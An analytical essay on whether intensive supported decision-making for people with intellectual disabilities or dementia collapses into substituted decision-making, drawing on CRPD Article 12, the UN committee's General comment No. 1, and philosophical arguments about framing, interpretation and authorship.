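# Whether the Line Between Supporting and Substituting a Decision Collapses

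## What it means to support a decision and to substitute one

In supported decision-making, a person with an intellectual disability, dementia, a brain injury or another condition that affects thinking makes their own decision, with help understanding, weighing or communicating it. In substituted decision-making, someone else makes the decision for them. The most familiar substitute is a court-appointed guardian. A supporter may be a relative, a friend, a paid worker or, more recently, an AI system. Disability organisations have campaigned for over thirty years to replace substitution with support, and since 2006 they have been able to base their arguments on a United Nations treaty. Their critics doubt that anyone can tell the two apart once the help becomes intensive. In their view, a supporter who picks the options, explains them and then interprets a faint sign of approval may be making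 the decision for the person.

### One move, two arrangements

Suppose that Ellen, who is forty and has an intellectual disability, has to leave her parents' house. She could share a flat with a friend or take a room in a group home nearer her sister. Her sister goes with her to see both, photographs the rooms, writes the rent and bus times on one sheet in short sentences, and asks Ellen to talk through an ordinary Tuesday in each place. Ellen wants the flat. Her sister tells her she thinks it is too far away, but Ellen still wants it. Strangers find Ellen's speech hard to follow, so her sister repeats her answer to the landlord, and Ellen signs the lease.

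Suppose instead that a court has found Ellen unable to make such decisions and has appointed a guardian. The guardian looks at both places, perhaps asks Ellen which she likes, compares costs and staffing, and signs for one of them. If Ellen objects, her objection does not by itself undo the contract. *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025) lists medical care, where to live and how to spend one's time among the choices that people lose under guardianship. Community Living Ontario's *Recommendations to Reduce Substitute Decision-Making and Increase Access to Supports for Decision-Making* (2024) says, as campaigners usually do, that a guardian decides for the person, while a supported person decides and keeps their legal status.

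The two cases differ in whose signature the law recognises and in what happens when Ellen and her helper disagree. Either kind of helper can be good or bad. A conscientious guardian might choose the flat because Ellen likes it, and a sister who dreaded the bus ride could have put Ellen off the flat by showing it to her on a wet afternoon with the heating off. The conversations in the two cases might sound alike.

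### Capacity in law and capacity in the mind

Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises. People who have it can sign contracts, buy a house and decide who inherits their property, while people who lack it cannot (De Sabbata, 2020, *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*). Mental capacity is the ability to understand, retain, weigh and communicate the information needed for a particular decision. It is, or purports to be, a psychological concept, whereas legal capacity depends on how a legal system treats a person's acts.

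Almost every legal system makes legal capacity depend on some version of mental capacity, according to *Article 12 CRPD* (Series and Nilsson, 2018), a commentary on the treaty provision at the centre of this dispute. Legal systems use three kinds of test. Under a status test, a diagnosis is enough to remove legal capacity, and under an outcome test, a decision that others find unreasonable is enough. A functional test looks at how the person decides. The test in England and Wales is whether they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice.

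Functional tests are the most popular of the three with reformers because they leave room for unwise choices. But mental capacity changes with the setting, including the support a person gets. De Sabbata describes people with dementia who seem to have no view about a decision until someone moves them to a quieter room or puts the question in simpler words. Ellen might pass the test with the photographs and the single sheet of paper in front of her, and fail it without them. A finding that she lacks capacity may therefore partly reflect the help she had that day.

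The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) goes much further and rejects all three tests. The committee is the expert body that monitors the treaty, and a general comment is its published interpretation of a provision. The committee accepts that decision-making skills vary from person to person but denies that a lack of them can justify taking away legal capacity. It argues that assessors apply the functional test to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the test wrongly assumes assessors can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind.

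John Dawson, whose objections De Sabbata reports, replies that any developed legal system is full of mental concepts such as intention, knowledge and foresight, and could not work without them. This objection has some merit. Series and Nilsson discuss an attempt by Liz Brosnan and Eilionóir Flynn, who are sympathetic to the committee, to define valid consent without any capacity test. Brosnan and Flynn still treat understanding as essential. Even if legal standing no longer depends on mental capacity, it can be hard to interpret a particular "yes" without asking what the person understood.

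### Standards for a decision

Whoever decides needs something to go by, and the literature has three main standards.

Under the best interests standard, others decide based on what they judge would be good for the person. *Freedom isn't free* (2026), an article on the English Mental Capacity Act, observes that the phrase is deliberately under-specified in English law and covers a wide range of situations. In practice, it once meant what doctors thought best. The Act now requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and their beliefs and values, so the English standard is less paternalistic than its name suggests.

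In substituted judgment, the substitute tries to make the choice the person would have made if able, which may not be the one the substitute thinks wise.

The disability convention's standard is a person's "will and preferences", which neither the convention nor the committee defines clearly. Opgenhaffen (2022), in *The Universal Right to Legal Capacity*, follows the psychiatrist George Szmukler in taking "will" to mean deeply held and fairly stable values and commitments, and "preferences" to mean present wishes or inclinations. The two can conflict, and Opgenhaffen gives the example of a person with dementia who refuses a vaccine for fear of the needle, after a lifetime of wanting to stay healthy and accepting vaccinations without trouble. Someone who knows that history should point out the discrepancy and help the person resolve it. If real efforts fail to establish what a person wants,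 the committee asks for the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences, which is meant to be different from a judgment about their best interests.

A standard sets what a decision should be based on, not who makes it, so a guardian could apply any of the three standards. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, argues for giving will and preferences more weight in English law while keeping some substitute decision-making. These positions are consistent, though they sometimes sound contradictory in the campaign literature.

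### From a Canadian task force to Article 12

The modern idea of support comes from Canada. In 1991 People First of Canada, an association of people with intellectual disabilities, called for an end to guardianship in the first resolution passed at its founding conference. Bach and Kerzner (2010), in *A New Paradigm for Protecting Autonomy and the Right to Legal Capacity*, record that a family-based organisation, the Canadian Association for Community Living (CACL), set up a task force on alternatives at about the same time. *Report of the CACL task force on alternatives to guardianship* (1992) proposed a model in which people make decisions about their own lives with the support of family and friends.

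*Future Directions in Supported Decision-Making* (Arstein-Kerslake, Watson and colleagues, 2017) credits that report with the first clear statement of the principles. Under these principles, every adult has a right to self-determination, with the support of people they choose, and everyone has a will and is capable of making choices. The principles also require the law to recognise this support and not to discriminate against people because of how capable they seem. The task force was responding to guardianship law, which it said rested on a "misconception that personal autonomy can only be exercised independently".

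Arstein-Kerslake and colleagues add that everybody decides with support. People ask friends about jobs and accountants about tax, and we still regard the decisions as their own. The comparison shows that people can get help and still decide for themselves. It is weaker as a defence of every degree of help, because most people who take advice can check it elsewhere or ignore it, while Ellen may have only her sister's account of the options.

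The idea became, or nearly became, international law in the negotiations for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities between 2002 and 2006. Series and Nilsson reconstruct the argument from official records and participants' memoirs. Canada proposed a text that would have let an independent authority find that a person could not exercise legal capacity even with support, and appoint a representative to act for them. Many states favoured this. The International Disability Caucus, a coalition of disabled people's organisations and their allies, insisted that the treaty abolish substitution altogether.

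In January 2006 the chair of the negotiations asked the Caucus whether any extreme cases called for a guardian. The Caucus answered that support "ranges from zero to 100 per cent". The chair then asked whether 100 per cent support was not simply substitution. The Caucus's representative replied that the aim was not to legitimise guardianship, and that a need for 100 per cent support would become 99 per cent, then 98, and so on. The reply makes sense as a statement of purpose, since it treats total dependence as a starting point from which a person can move. But the representative did not say what to call the arrangement while support was still at 100 per cent, which was the chair's question.

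To resolve the dispute, Canada itself suggested omitting any statement from the treaty on whether states could keep substitution, and the Caucus and many states agreed. Some states still insisted on guardianship, and a further compromise text combined safeguards like those in guardianship law with safeguards that the Caucus wanted for support. The legal scholar Amita Dhanda, who took part, called the result "periscope-like" because each delegation could see what it wanted in it. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2006.

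Article 12 of the finished treaty requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others" and to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", guard against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and ensure that any measure lasts for the shortest time possible and is regularly and independently reviewed. The article does not use the terms "supported decision-making" or "substituted decision-making".

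Both camps have since searched the drafting records. Wayne Martin and colleagues at the Essex Autonomy Project, a British research group, argue that the framers did not intend abolition, because no state's representative explicitly called for it. Series and Nilsson note that Mexico and Lebanon had spoken against surrogate decision-making at the fourth session. Dhanda, a leading advocate of abolition, concedes that the wording does not prohibit substitution and could even serve to justify it. Canada, Australia, Norway, the Netherlands, Poland, Egypt, Estonia and Singapore wanted to keep substitution and, as a precaution, declared on ratifying that they read Article 12 as allowing substitution, guardianship or the removal of legal capacity. Ireland did the same in 2018. The records are stronger evidence that the silence was deliberate than they are for either camp's account of what it meant.

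### How the committee defines substitution

*General comment No. 1* was the committee's attempt to end the ambiguity. Support, the committee wrote, "should never amount to substitute decision-making", and states must abolish substitute regimes outright; running support schemes alongside them is not enough. Paragraph 27 says what such a regime is. It has three features:

(a) the law removes legal capacity from a person, even for a single decision;

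(b) someone other than the person can appoint the substitute, and can do so against the person's will;

(c) the substitute decides by what others believe to be the person's objective best interests, and not by the person's own will and preferences.

The 2014 text put "and" before the last feature, so on a natural reading a regime had to have all three to count as substitution. A law that took away Ellen's legal capacity, imposed a guardian on her and ordered the guardian to follow her wishes would not have counted, because it lacked feature (c). The committee's *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed the "and" to "or", so any one feature is enough. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates*, a commentary on the change, says that the new wording covers a much wider group of legal frameworks and interprets it as what the committee had always meant. That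 interpretation seems right, given how sweeping the rest of the document is. However, De Sabbata in 2020 and Opgenhaffen in 2022 both still gave the list with "and".

The committee has maintained this position. In its 2025 findings on Finland, compiled with its other country reports by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it expressed concern about the large number of disabled people under guardianship and the lack of measures to replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making.

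Paragraph 29 sets out the requirements for a system of support. Support must be available to everyone, however great their needs, at little or no cost, and must not depend on a mental capacity assessment. Even its most intensive forms must follow the person's will and preferences. People must be able to get support even if they communicate in an unusual way that very few others understand. The state must legally recognize the supporters a person chooses and help create support for people who have nobody. It may not use support as a reason to limit other rights, such as the right to vote or marry.

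Two further requirements give the person and outsiders some control over the supporter. The person must be able to refuse support, and to end or change the relationship at any time. Third parties must be able to verify who the supporter is, and to challenge the supporter's actions if they believe these depart from what the person wants. If the landlord suspects that the "yes" he heard was the sister's and not Ellen's, he must be able to report it to someone. Both requirements are hard to meet when only one or two people can understand someone's signals. An outsider who doubts the interpretation then has little to check it against, and the person may need the supporter's help even to dismiss the supporter.

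Dawson also complains that the committee never makes clear when support becomes substitution in cases where others have to reconstruct what a person would want. The text supports his complaint. Paragraph 27 describes legal regimes, and its features (b) and (c) already use the term "substitute decision maker", so we can't use them to determine whether Ellen's sister has become one. Paragraph 29 describes what a support system must offer. The committee separately requires protection against undue influence, with signs such as fear, threat or manipulation, but a patient and honest sister could do all the deciding without showing any of these signs.

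### Two meanings of "substitute"

Opgenhaffen argues that much of the quarrel is about vocabulary. Traditionally, a decision is substituted when a third party makes it, whether or not the person would have wanted it. The committee, on Opgenhaffen's reading, objects only to decisions the person would not have wanted. Suppose a patient cannot express any wish, and a relative chooses the treatment based on what the patient used to say. A traditional lawyer would call this substitution, but in the committee's vocabulary it is support, and the patient keeps their legal capacity because the relative has only voiced their will.

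The committee did not propose leaving unconscious patients without anyone to decide for them, so critics who warn that abolition would do this misread the proposal. Series and Nilsson advise treating "supported" and "substituted" as terms of art that may not carry their everyday meaning. In Ellen's case, the new vocabulary has the surprising result that a guardian who takes the flat because Ellen wants it has supported her, while a sister who manoeuvres her into the group home has substituted Ellen's decision.

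But Opgenhaffen relies on the uncorrected paragraph 27. Under the corrected text, which uses "or", a decision that fits the person's wishes perfectly can still come from a substitute regime if the law removed the person's capacity or allowed others to impose the decision-maker. Ellen's obliging guardian is therefore a substitute again. Opgenhaffen's reading captures feature (c) but not the other two, which concern how the decision-maker got the power to decide. The patient's relative still counts as a supporter, provided that the law has neither removed the patient's capacity nor allowed anyone to impose the relative as decision-maker against the patient's will. Part of the disagreement is substantive, because Ireland and the other states that made declarations want to keep a power to decide on someone's behalf and the committee wants them to give it up, whatever either side calls it.

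### Authority and authorship

Both vocabularies conflate two questions that can have different answers. The first is who has the authority to decide, meaning whose yes or no takes effect and who can refuse, reverse or end the arrangement. The second is who authored the decision, meaning whose beliefs, values and choices determined its content.

When Ellen talks through her Tuesdays and picks the flat over her sister's objection, she has both authority over the decision and authorship of it. If her sister deliberately schedules the viewing for the cold, wet afternoon and Ellen picks the group home as intended, Ellen still has the authority because the lease needs her signature, but the decision is largely her sister's work. If a guardian signs for the flat because Ellen asked for it, the guardian has the authority and Ellen is the author. If the guardian instead decides on the basis of costs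 and staffing, the guardian has both the authority and the authorship.

Authorship comes in degrees, and two people can share it. It also differs from fit. A stranger who knew Ellen's tastes could choose the same flat she would have chosen without her taking any part, so a decision can match "what the person would have wanted" even though the person is in no sense its author. Authority is easier to locate than authorship because a legislature can assign it. A statute can declare that Ellen decides, and from then on her signature counts, but it cannot make her the author of the decision in the same way.

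Features (a) and (b) of the corrected paragraph 27 and the right to dismiss a supporter are all about authority. The critics' complaint about framed options and faint signals is first about authorship. The Caucus's "100 per cent support" would leave all the authority with the person while somebody else supplied the whole content of the decision. The critics take that to be a politer form of substitution. Its defenders think that keeping the authority changes the person's position even then, because the person can still contest what was done in their name.

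## Arguments that intensive support becomes substitution

Critics make four main arguments that "100 per cent support" is simply substitution: support becomes substitution by small steps, nobody can present options neutrally, interpreting people's preferences changes those preferences, and a decision is not a person's own unless she guides or endorses it. Both sides tend not to separate these arguments, though some are much stronger than others and they lead to different conclusions.

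### Seven steps from informing to deciding

Suppose Ellen's parents are well and glad to have her at home, so the question is whether she should leave at all. Her sister helps her decide. The sister does more at each step below, and from the fifth step onwards Ellen's disability is severe enough that she does not speak.

1. Giving information. The sister tells Ellen that a flat nearby has come free, what it costs, and that their parents are happy for her to stay.
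2. Explaining. She goes through what leaving would mean: who would cook, who would be there at night, how often Ellen would see their mother.
3. Narrowing the options. The council lists eleven vacancies. The sister drops eight and shows Ellen the other three.
4. Recommending. She tells Ellen that she thinks it is time to go.
5. Interpreting ambiguous signals. Ellen smiles in one of the flats and cries at home that evening. Her sister takes the smile for a yes and the tears for tiredness.
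6. Wording the decision. The sister writes to the housing officer that Ellen has thought it over and wants a place of her own.
7. Deciding with no signal. Ellen does not react to the flats, the photographs or any talk of moving. Her sister concludes that she would want to go, and arranges it.

Families move along a list like this in both directions. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) observes in a discussion paper that many relatives with a guardian's powers behave much as campaigners want supporters to behave, while supporters at times do almost exactly what substitutes do. For *A Real Bucket of Worms* (2019), Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues interviewed 25 people with dementia and 32 relatives in Australia. Some participants did not see a difference between support and substitution until the interviewers explained it. In earlier work, the same group had found that couples mixed independent,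 joint, supported and substitute decisions in everyday life.

The continuum argument starts from this gradual change:

1. Giving Ellen information is support.
2. Each kind of help on the list differs only slightly from the next.
3. A slight difference in help cannot turn support into substitution.
4. Therefore deciding for Ellen with no signal from her is support.

The International Disability Caucus took a similar view of 100 per cent support. Critics run the argument backwards. They reason that deciding for Ellen with no signal is plainly substitution and that slight differences cannot change that, so narrowing her options and even explaining them must be substitution too. The same two middle premises can therefore be used to classify the whole list as either support or substitution. The premise most likely to be false is that a slight difference never matters. Philosophers call this pattern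 of reasoning the paradox of the heap: taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, no particular minute separates day from night, but noon is still different from midnight. The lack of a sharp boundary shows only that some cases will be hard to classify.

The steps in the list are also less gradual than the argument requires. As long as Ellen can answer for herself, the housing officer can ask her again, on another day and without her sister in the room. Once her sister is interpreting smiles and tears, Ellen's answer reaches other people only through her sister. The list jumps again at the end, where Ellen's contribution goes from very little to none. A response still differs from no response, even though her sister may not be able to tell whether a blink was one.

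More help also does not always mean more influence. A sister who spends an hour working out which photograph Ellen is looking at may add almost nothing to the content of the decision, while a sister who says "I'd stay, if I were you" to someone anxious to please may settle it in five seconds. "Intensive" can refer to effort or to influence, but only influence affects whose decision it is.

Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, accepts that the line is unclear in practice but argues that supporting and substituting a decision still differ in kind. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Groll. Bob and Carl both refuse a feeding tube. Bob is capable of making medical decisions, so his will is what Groll calls "structurally decisive". His refusal has the force of an order, and the surgeon should set aside her own view of what would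 be good for him. Carl lacks that capacity, so the surgeon weighs his health against the distress that forcing a tube on him would cause, and she decides against it because he does not want it. Carl's will is only "substantively decisive", meaning that it carried the most weight in a decision that was hers. If she told Bob that she had decided against the tube because he didn't want it, he could fairly object that the decision wasn't hers to make.

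On Barclay's definition, supporters treat the person's will as structurally decisive, while surrogates at most give it a great deal of weight. Suppose Ellen says she wants to stay at home, but her sister thinks she would be happier in the flat. If her sister is a supporter, Ellen's answer settles the question, whereas a surrogate would weigh it against other considerations. This distinction applies whether her sister gave her one leaflet or spent a month explaining.

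The definition does not favour support in every case, and Barclay does not want it to. She describes a woman she calls Rose, who refused treatment for lymphoma while believing that people were shooting her in the legs. Rose's carers gave her extensive help with the decision, then treated her refusal as final, and she died. Barclay thinks a surrogate might also have let Rose refuse, to spare her intolerable distress, but would at least have counted the loss of her life as a reason to treat her.

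Barclay's distinction answers the continuum argument only as long as the person has a will that others can obey. As she points out, nobody can treat a person's will as decisive without good grounds for thinking they know what it is. Those grounds are shaky when Ellen smiles in the flat and cries at home, and there are none when she does not react at all. The distinction is also about authority, so it does not rule out a sister who would obey whatever Ellen says but has already steered her towards saying what the sister wants to hear.

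### Framing

The framing argument concerns this kind of steering:

1. A supporter who presents options has to select them, put them in some order and describe them.
2. Selection, order and description influence what people choose.
3. Therefore no supporter is neutral.
4. A supporter who is not neutral makes part of the decision.
5. Therefore all support is partly substitution.

The argument is sound up to the claim that no supporter is neutral. Ellen's sister could ask whether Ellen wants to stay with Mum and Dad or go and live with strangers. She could also ask whether Ellen wants to keep her old bedroom or have her own front door. Both questions describe the options accurately. If she asks both, one still has to come first, and neither mentions trying the flat for a month. Saying nothing doesn't help, because then Ellen stays at home by default. Donnelly discusses the philosopher Eva Kittay's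 ideal of the "transparent caregiver", who keeps her own needs separate from those of the person she looks after. A sister who fully met this ideal would still have to choose how to word the question.

The problem is the next premise, that anyone who is not neutral makes part of the decision. Restaurants choose what goes on the menu, and estate agents choose which flat to show first. If this kind of influence amounted to substitution, nobody would make their own decisions, and the word "substitution" would no longer distinguish guardianship from a chat with a friend. Still, the same framing can affect Ellen far more, because she depends on her sister's account.

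David, one of the people with dementia whom Sinclair and colleagues interviewed, described how his partner narrowed a choice of restaurants to two or three where he would be able to function. He was pleased with this, and said it saved him from having to dismiss the other places and fitted what he would have chosen anyway. David could judge that because he had some idea of what his partner had left out. Ellen has never heard of the eight vacancies her sister dropped, so she can agree to one of the remaining three but can't tell whether the narrowing served her.

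In *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, Skowron (2019) illustrates framing at its worst with a controlling carer who asks "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever the person does something independent, but never when they do something that deepens their dependence. Any one of these questions might come from a careful supporter. Over years, the pattern can wear away someone's will to be independent, and a person who grows up with such a carer may never develop one. Skowron contrasts this with an interpreter who asks for the person's opinion on every available option, including some they had not known about. This also changes what people want, but by giving them more to choose from.

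Neither the carer nor the interpreter is neutral, so neutrality cannot be what separates support from substitution. The framing argument shows that neutrality is the wrong thing to ask of a supporter, but not that the controlling carer and the careful interpreter are doing the same thing. A critic who calls both of them substitutes overlooks the difference that matters most to the person being supported. A single conversation is also poor evidence, as the carer's case shows. An observer who watched Ellen's sister for one afternoon could not tell whether she asks "are you sure?" as often about staying as about leaving.

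### Best interpretation

The UN committee added the "best interpretation" standard to its general comment after the first draft. Skowron traces it to a 2014 submission from the Canadian Association for Community Living, whose task force had proposed the support model two decades earlier. The association granted that nobody can always interpret a person's will with certainty, but wrote that "there are always better interpretations than others".

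The committee's final text asks for interpretation where it is "not practicable to determine" a person's will and preferences. Interpretation normally starts from something known, so it is unclear how a supporter can interpret will and preferences that nobody has been able to determine.

Skowron answers that determining and interpreting were never separate activities. Steve and Janet are out shopping, and Steve says, "I want to go home." Janet presumes that he means their house, and that he means now. When she protests that they have only just arrived, he explains that he is tired of London and wants to go back to Scotland. To accept the correction, she has to presume that a later clarification overrides an earlier remark. If he looked flustered, and had just seen that his first remark hurt her, she might doubt that presumption too. Each correction depends on further presumptions, so Janet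 never learns what Steve wants without interpreting him. If Skowron is right, everyone uses best interpretation all the time, and the committee is asking people to keep doing it when it becomes difficult. Donnelly and others instead take it to be a special procedure for people whose wishes are unclear.

Interpreting what someone wants can also change what they want. Skowron imagines that Zhuangzi asks Huizi what he would like to eat, and Huizi isn't sure. Zhuangzi mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time. "Oh yes, fish," says Huizi. "Perfect." Skowron holds that Huizi, who had only wanted something to eat, formed a preference for fish in response to the suggestion. Saying that Zhuangzi uncovered a wish Huizi already had would give Zhuangzi the credit for something Huizi did. Deeper commitments can start the same way. Someone who is truly unsure whether to divorce may sit up all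 night with a friend and have decided by morning.

A critic can turn these observations into an argument against intensive support:

1. Supporters have to interpret the person's preferences, and they use their own presumptions to do it.
2. Interpreting preferences can alter or create them.
3. Therefore the preference that a supporter reports may be partly the supporter's work.
4. A decision based on such a preference is partly the supporter's decision.

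How damaging this is depends on what makes an interpretation the best one. On what Skowron calls the epistemic reading, the best interpretation is the one that gives the interpreter the most accurate understanding of the person's will and preferences. He finds this assumption on both sides of the debate. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake, whose work influenced the general comment, write of a person's "true will and preferences", and sceptics reply that these often can't be known. But accuracy can't be the only standard if interpretation changes people. The controlling carer may correctly conclude that the person no longer wants to be independent, and on the epistemic reading that would be the best interpretation.

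Skowron prefers a process reading, on which an interpretation is best because of how the interpreter arrived at it. Accuracy still counts, but so do the presumptions the interpreter started from and the effects on the person, and the tests come from the convention's list of rights. An interpreter who abuses someone until they want whatever the abuser wants may report their wishes accurately, but has breached Article 16, which protects against abuse. Because Article 27 covers work, an interpreter may presume that a person would like the chance of a paid job, but only while giving them an opportunity to show otherwise. The interpreter may consider what is good for the person, but may not let that decide the interpretation. If someone isn't eating, the interpreter can raise the subject and argue with them, but may not declare, regardless of what the person says and does, that they "really" want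 to eat.

This is a good reply to the critic's last premise. Huizi's order of fish was his own, even though Zhuangzi gave him the idea, because he was free to ask for noodles instead. Likewise, if Ellen warms to the idea of leaving while talking it through with her sister, the conversation has helped form her preference without making it her sister's.

The reply weakens as the person loses the ability to object. Skowron acknowledges that people with severe communication difficulties are less able to correct wrong presumptions, but argues that this is all the more reason not to reduce "best" to "true", since accuracy is least likely in these cases. That seems right, but the decision then depends more on the supporter's presumptions, with less to check them. The convention's rights don't always settle the matter either. Skowron gives the example of a person who wants to leave an institution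 and stay healthy, but would probably neglect their medication outside. The convention protects both independent living and health. A daily visit to remind them might resolve the conflict if they agree to it, but someone has to find out whether they do.

Skowron himself concludes that the interpreter decides in one of his cases. Gary has a severe learning disability and has been terrified of hospitals since a childhood trauma. He enjoys his life, but he probably has pneumonia, which only a hospital can treat. He may be unable to think about hospitals at all, let alone weigh his fear of them against his wish to live. An interpreter may then have to choose between Gary's wish to avoid hospital and his wish to live. Skowron insists that the interpreter be clear that "it is them, not Gary" who is choosing, and warns against hiding the choice behind talk of Gary's authentic self or life story.

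Donnelly reaches a similar point from the opposite side of the debate. She accepts that in simple matters we may presume that people want to be warm, comfortable and well fed. But she argues that in harder ones, best interpretation lets people claim knowledge they don't have about someone who cannot contradict them. She quotes Kittay on her daughter Sesha, who has profound impairments: "When Sesha is ill, we don't know what bothers her". If a devoted mother and a carer of many years can't tell what hurts, a court should not pretend to know what Sesha would want done about it. Donnelly calls the pretence a "legal subterfuge", a term from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, because it conceals that someone is exercising power. Skowron replies that worries about unknowable preferences apply mainly to the epistemic reading. But he and Donnelly agree that, even on his process reading, an interpreter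 who resolves Gary's conflict and records the result as Gary's will is concealing something.

### The mental prosthesis and the tailor's suit

In 2009 the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis defended intensive support by comparing a helper, whom they call a trustee, to an artificial limb. A prosthetic leg does some of the work of a missing leg without anyone mistaking it for the original. Similarly, they propose, a trustee's reasoning "can execute part or all of a subject's own thinking processes" without replacing the subject's ideas with the trustee's. This holds on the condition that the person is the sole inspiration for the idea of a good life that the trustee puts forward, and that every part of that idea is particular to her. They add that this differs only in extent from the help everyone gets from other people in forming values.

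Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that inspiring something is not the same as doing it. A tailor may cut a suit so closely to one customer that it would fit nobody else, but the tailor made it. The customer can mention where it pinches, and in their view she is still too passive to count as its co-creator. Their own argument is short:

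1. A surrogate's act counts as a person's own only if she guides or endorses it.
2. Some people cannot guide or endorse what a surrogate decides.
3. Therefore those decisions are not theirs, however well they suit them.

Wasserman and McMahan illustrate the first premise with a physical case. If I move your arm in a way you enjoy, I have helped you move it only if you contributed to the movement, directed it or authorised it. Voting works the same way. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes that guardians vote for citizens who cannot form a view about the candidates. Wasserman and McMahan answer that such a guardian can vote in the citizen's interests but cannot carry out a choice the citizen never made. The right to vote also includes the right to vote badly, which no guardian could responsibly do on someone else's behalf.

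They limit the second premise to people with what they call radical cognitive limitations, who cannot see themselves as existing over time or engage in simple practical reasoning. They do not dispute that assistance increases the autonomy of many or most people with milder limitations, and they acknowledge that people's potential is often unknown and easy to underestimate. They also think the problem is much less acute for someone who could once decide, because a surrogate who follows earlier instructions or stated values can claim to be carrying out that person's will. If a woman with advanced dementia used to tell everyone that she would never leave her house, her family can follow that wish, but Ellen's family has no such wish to follow if she has never been able to form a view about where to live.

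The suit comparison is harsher than the condition it illustrates. A customer who orders a suit, complains about the shoulders and finally accepts it has chosen the suit, even though she did not make it, so the choice is hers by the test of guiding or endorsing. Most supported people are in that position. They only need to be able to accept a plan, reject it or ask for changes, and do not have to draft it themselves. The comparison shows that a passive person did not author the content of a decision, but she may still have had authority over it.

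What counts as endorsement is less clear. Ellen's smile in the flat might mean that she wants to live there or that the sun was coming in. Enjoying a visit doesn't endorse moving house, just as enjoying the movement of one's arm doesn't authorise the movement. This problem disappears in the version where Ellen doesn't react to anything, because nothing she does could count as endorsement on any test. Wasserman and McMahan make a similar point about facilitated communication, in which a helper assists a disabled person to type. They say that people argue about who wrote the messages, but that this question can't arise for someone unable to form the thoughts in them.

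Barclay also objects to the comparison between a trustee and a prosthesis. A runner straps on her artificial leg and controls it, whereas a person with profound disabilities may have no way to switch her trustee on or off. A trustee also has a mind of her own, unlike an artificial leg. She might try to extrapolate only from the person's known likes and dislikes, but these are not enough to settle every decision. Barclay describes a parent who says that her son does not want a feeding tube because he loves food, although the staff where he lives regularly have to call an ambulance when he chokes. Barclay loves food too, but says she would reconsider a feeding tube if her life depended on having one. The trustee therefore has to supply the rest of the reasoning, and under the theory this part also counts as the person's own.

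Barclay also finds it disrespectful to claim to know another mind so completely. She imagines Ken, who answers for his partner whenever he can, telling doctors and colleagues what his partner values and would like. Most people would be indignant, partly because Ken assumes he can see everything in her mind. Barclay thinks that people with profound disabilities deserve the same indignation on their behalf. Of all her objections, this one is the strongest against confident supporters and the weakest against tentative ones. In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard also reject the prosthesis and replace it with non-domination, the idea that nobody should hold unchecked power over the person.

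### Total support and facilitated decisions

When Ellen gives no signal and her sister arranges the move, some campaigners call the arrangement total support and attribute the decision to Ellen. Sinclair and colleagues call that a "legal fiction", because it credits a person with a decision that she could not communicate and that somebody else made. They worry that the name may also shield supporters who overstep their role in less extreme cases. They would reserve "support" for help that lets the person see herself as making the decision, even if others carry it out. Beyond that point they prefer "representative", a term that two Australian law reform commissions had already proposed.

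The legal fiction that a company is a person works well enough, but this one may harm Ellen. The LCO notes that if a supported decision belongs entirely to the supported person, so does the legal responsibility for it. Ellen could then owe rent on a flat she never knew she had taken.

Burch's *Autonomy, Respect, and the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in Crisis* makes the most detailed case for calling such decisions substitution. His target is what he calls the will and preferences approach, which he finds chiefly in the work of Bach and Kerzner, though critics sometimes treat the paper as a refutation of the UN committee. He says the approach has influenced the committee, which has not explicitly endorsed it. On this approach, a decision is a person's own if it is consistent with her identity over time, no matter who makes it. A "facilitated" decision can therefore be hers even if she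 is unaware of it.

Burch offers five reasons for doubt. First, many decisions lose their point without understanding. Socrates would not be a hero of autonomy if he had drunk the hemlock without knowing what it was, or if somebody had arranged his death while he was unconscious because it was in character. Second, some people do not experience their lives as one continuous story and might reject the test. Third, even when people do, their supporters may know too little of the story to apply it. Fourth, the test gives the law no fair way to decide when to hold people responsible for decisions they never understood. Fifth, it invites manipulation, since in practice a decision may "fit" whenever the supporter says it does. The second objection is the weakest, because a supporter could use a different test for people without a continuous story. The objections about understanding, responsibility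 and manipulation are much harder to answer.

Burch also objects to how the approach handles emergencies. Bach and Kerzner describe a young man with a psychosocial disorder who becomes so hostile and paranoid that his supporters can no longer find in his behaviour a will consistent with who he has been. They may then start procedures for his recovery without his consent, and the theory treats this as restoring his autonomy, not overriding it. Burch calls this "a kind of doublespeak". If the young man says he wants to go home and his supporters stop him because they think they know him better, they have denied him a decision, perhaps rightly. Burch concludes that facilitated decisions are "substitute decisions masquerading as support". He does not oppose every such intervention, but he wants whoever carries it out to admit the trade-off.

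The charge is partly unfair to Bach and Kerzner. The LCO summarises their proposal as having three statuses. People with legally independent status can understand and communicate a decision, with help if they need it. People with supported status have at least one person who knows them well and can discern their will or intention. People with facilitated status have nobody who can do that, so a facilitator acts on the best interpretation of what they want. Bach and Kerzner therefore give facilitated decisions a separate name instead of simply counting them as support. But as Burch points out, their facilitator does the job of a substitute who uses substituted judgment, since both try to choose as the person would have chosen. The separate name distinguishes facilitation from support but obscures this similarity to substitution.

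### Three conclusions that critics run together

A critic who says that intensive support "is really" substitution could mean that there is no difference between the two, that the boundary between them is vague, or that some arrangements are mislabeled as support.

None of the four arguments shows that support and substitution are the same, and two of them rely on there being a difference. Wasserman and McMahan can deny that a surrogate's decision belongs to the person only because they have some idea of what would make it hers. Burch's claim that facilitated decisions masquerade as support makes sense only if real support exists. Anyone who used the continuum or the framing argument to reject the distinction would also lose the main complaint against guardianship, which is that guardians take away decisions that people could have made.

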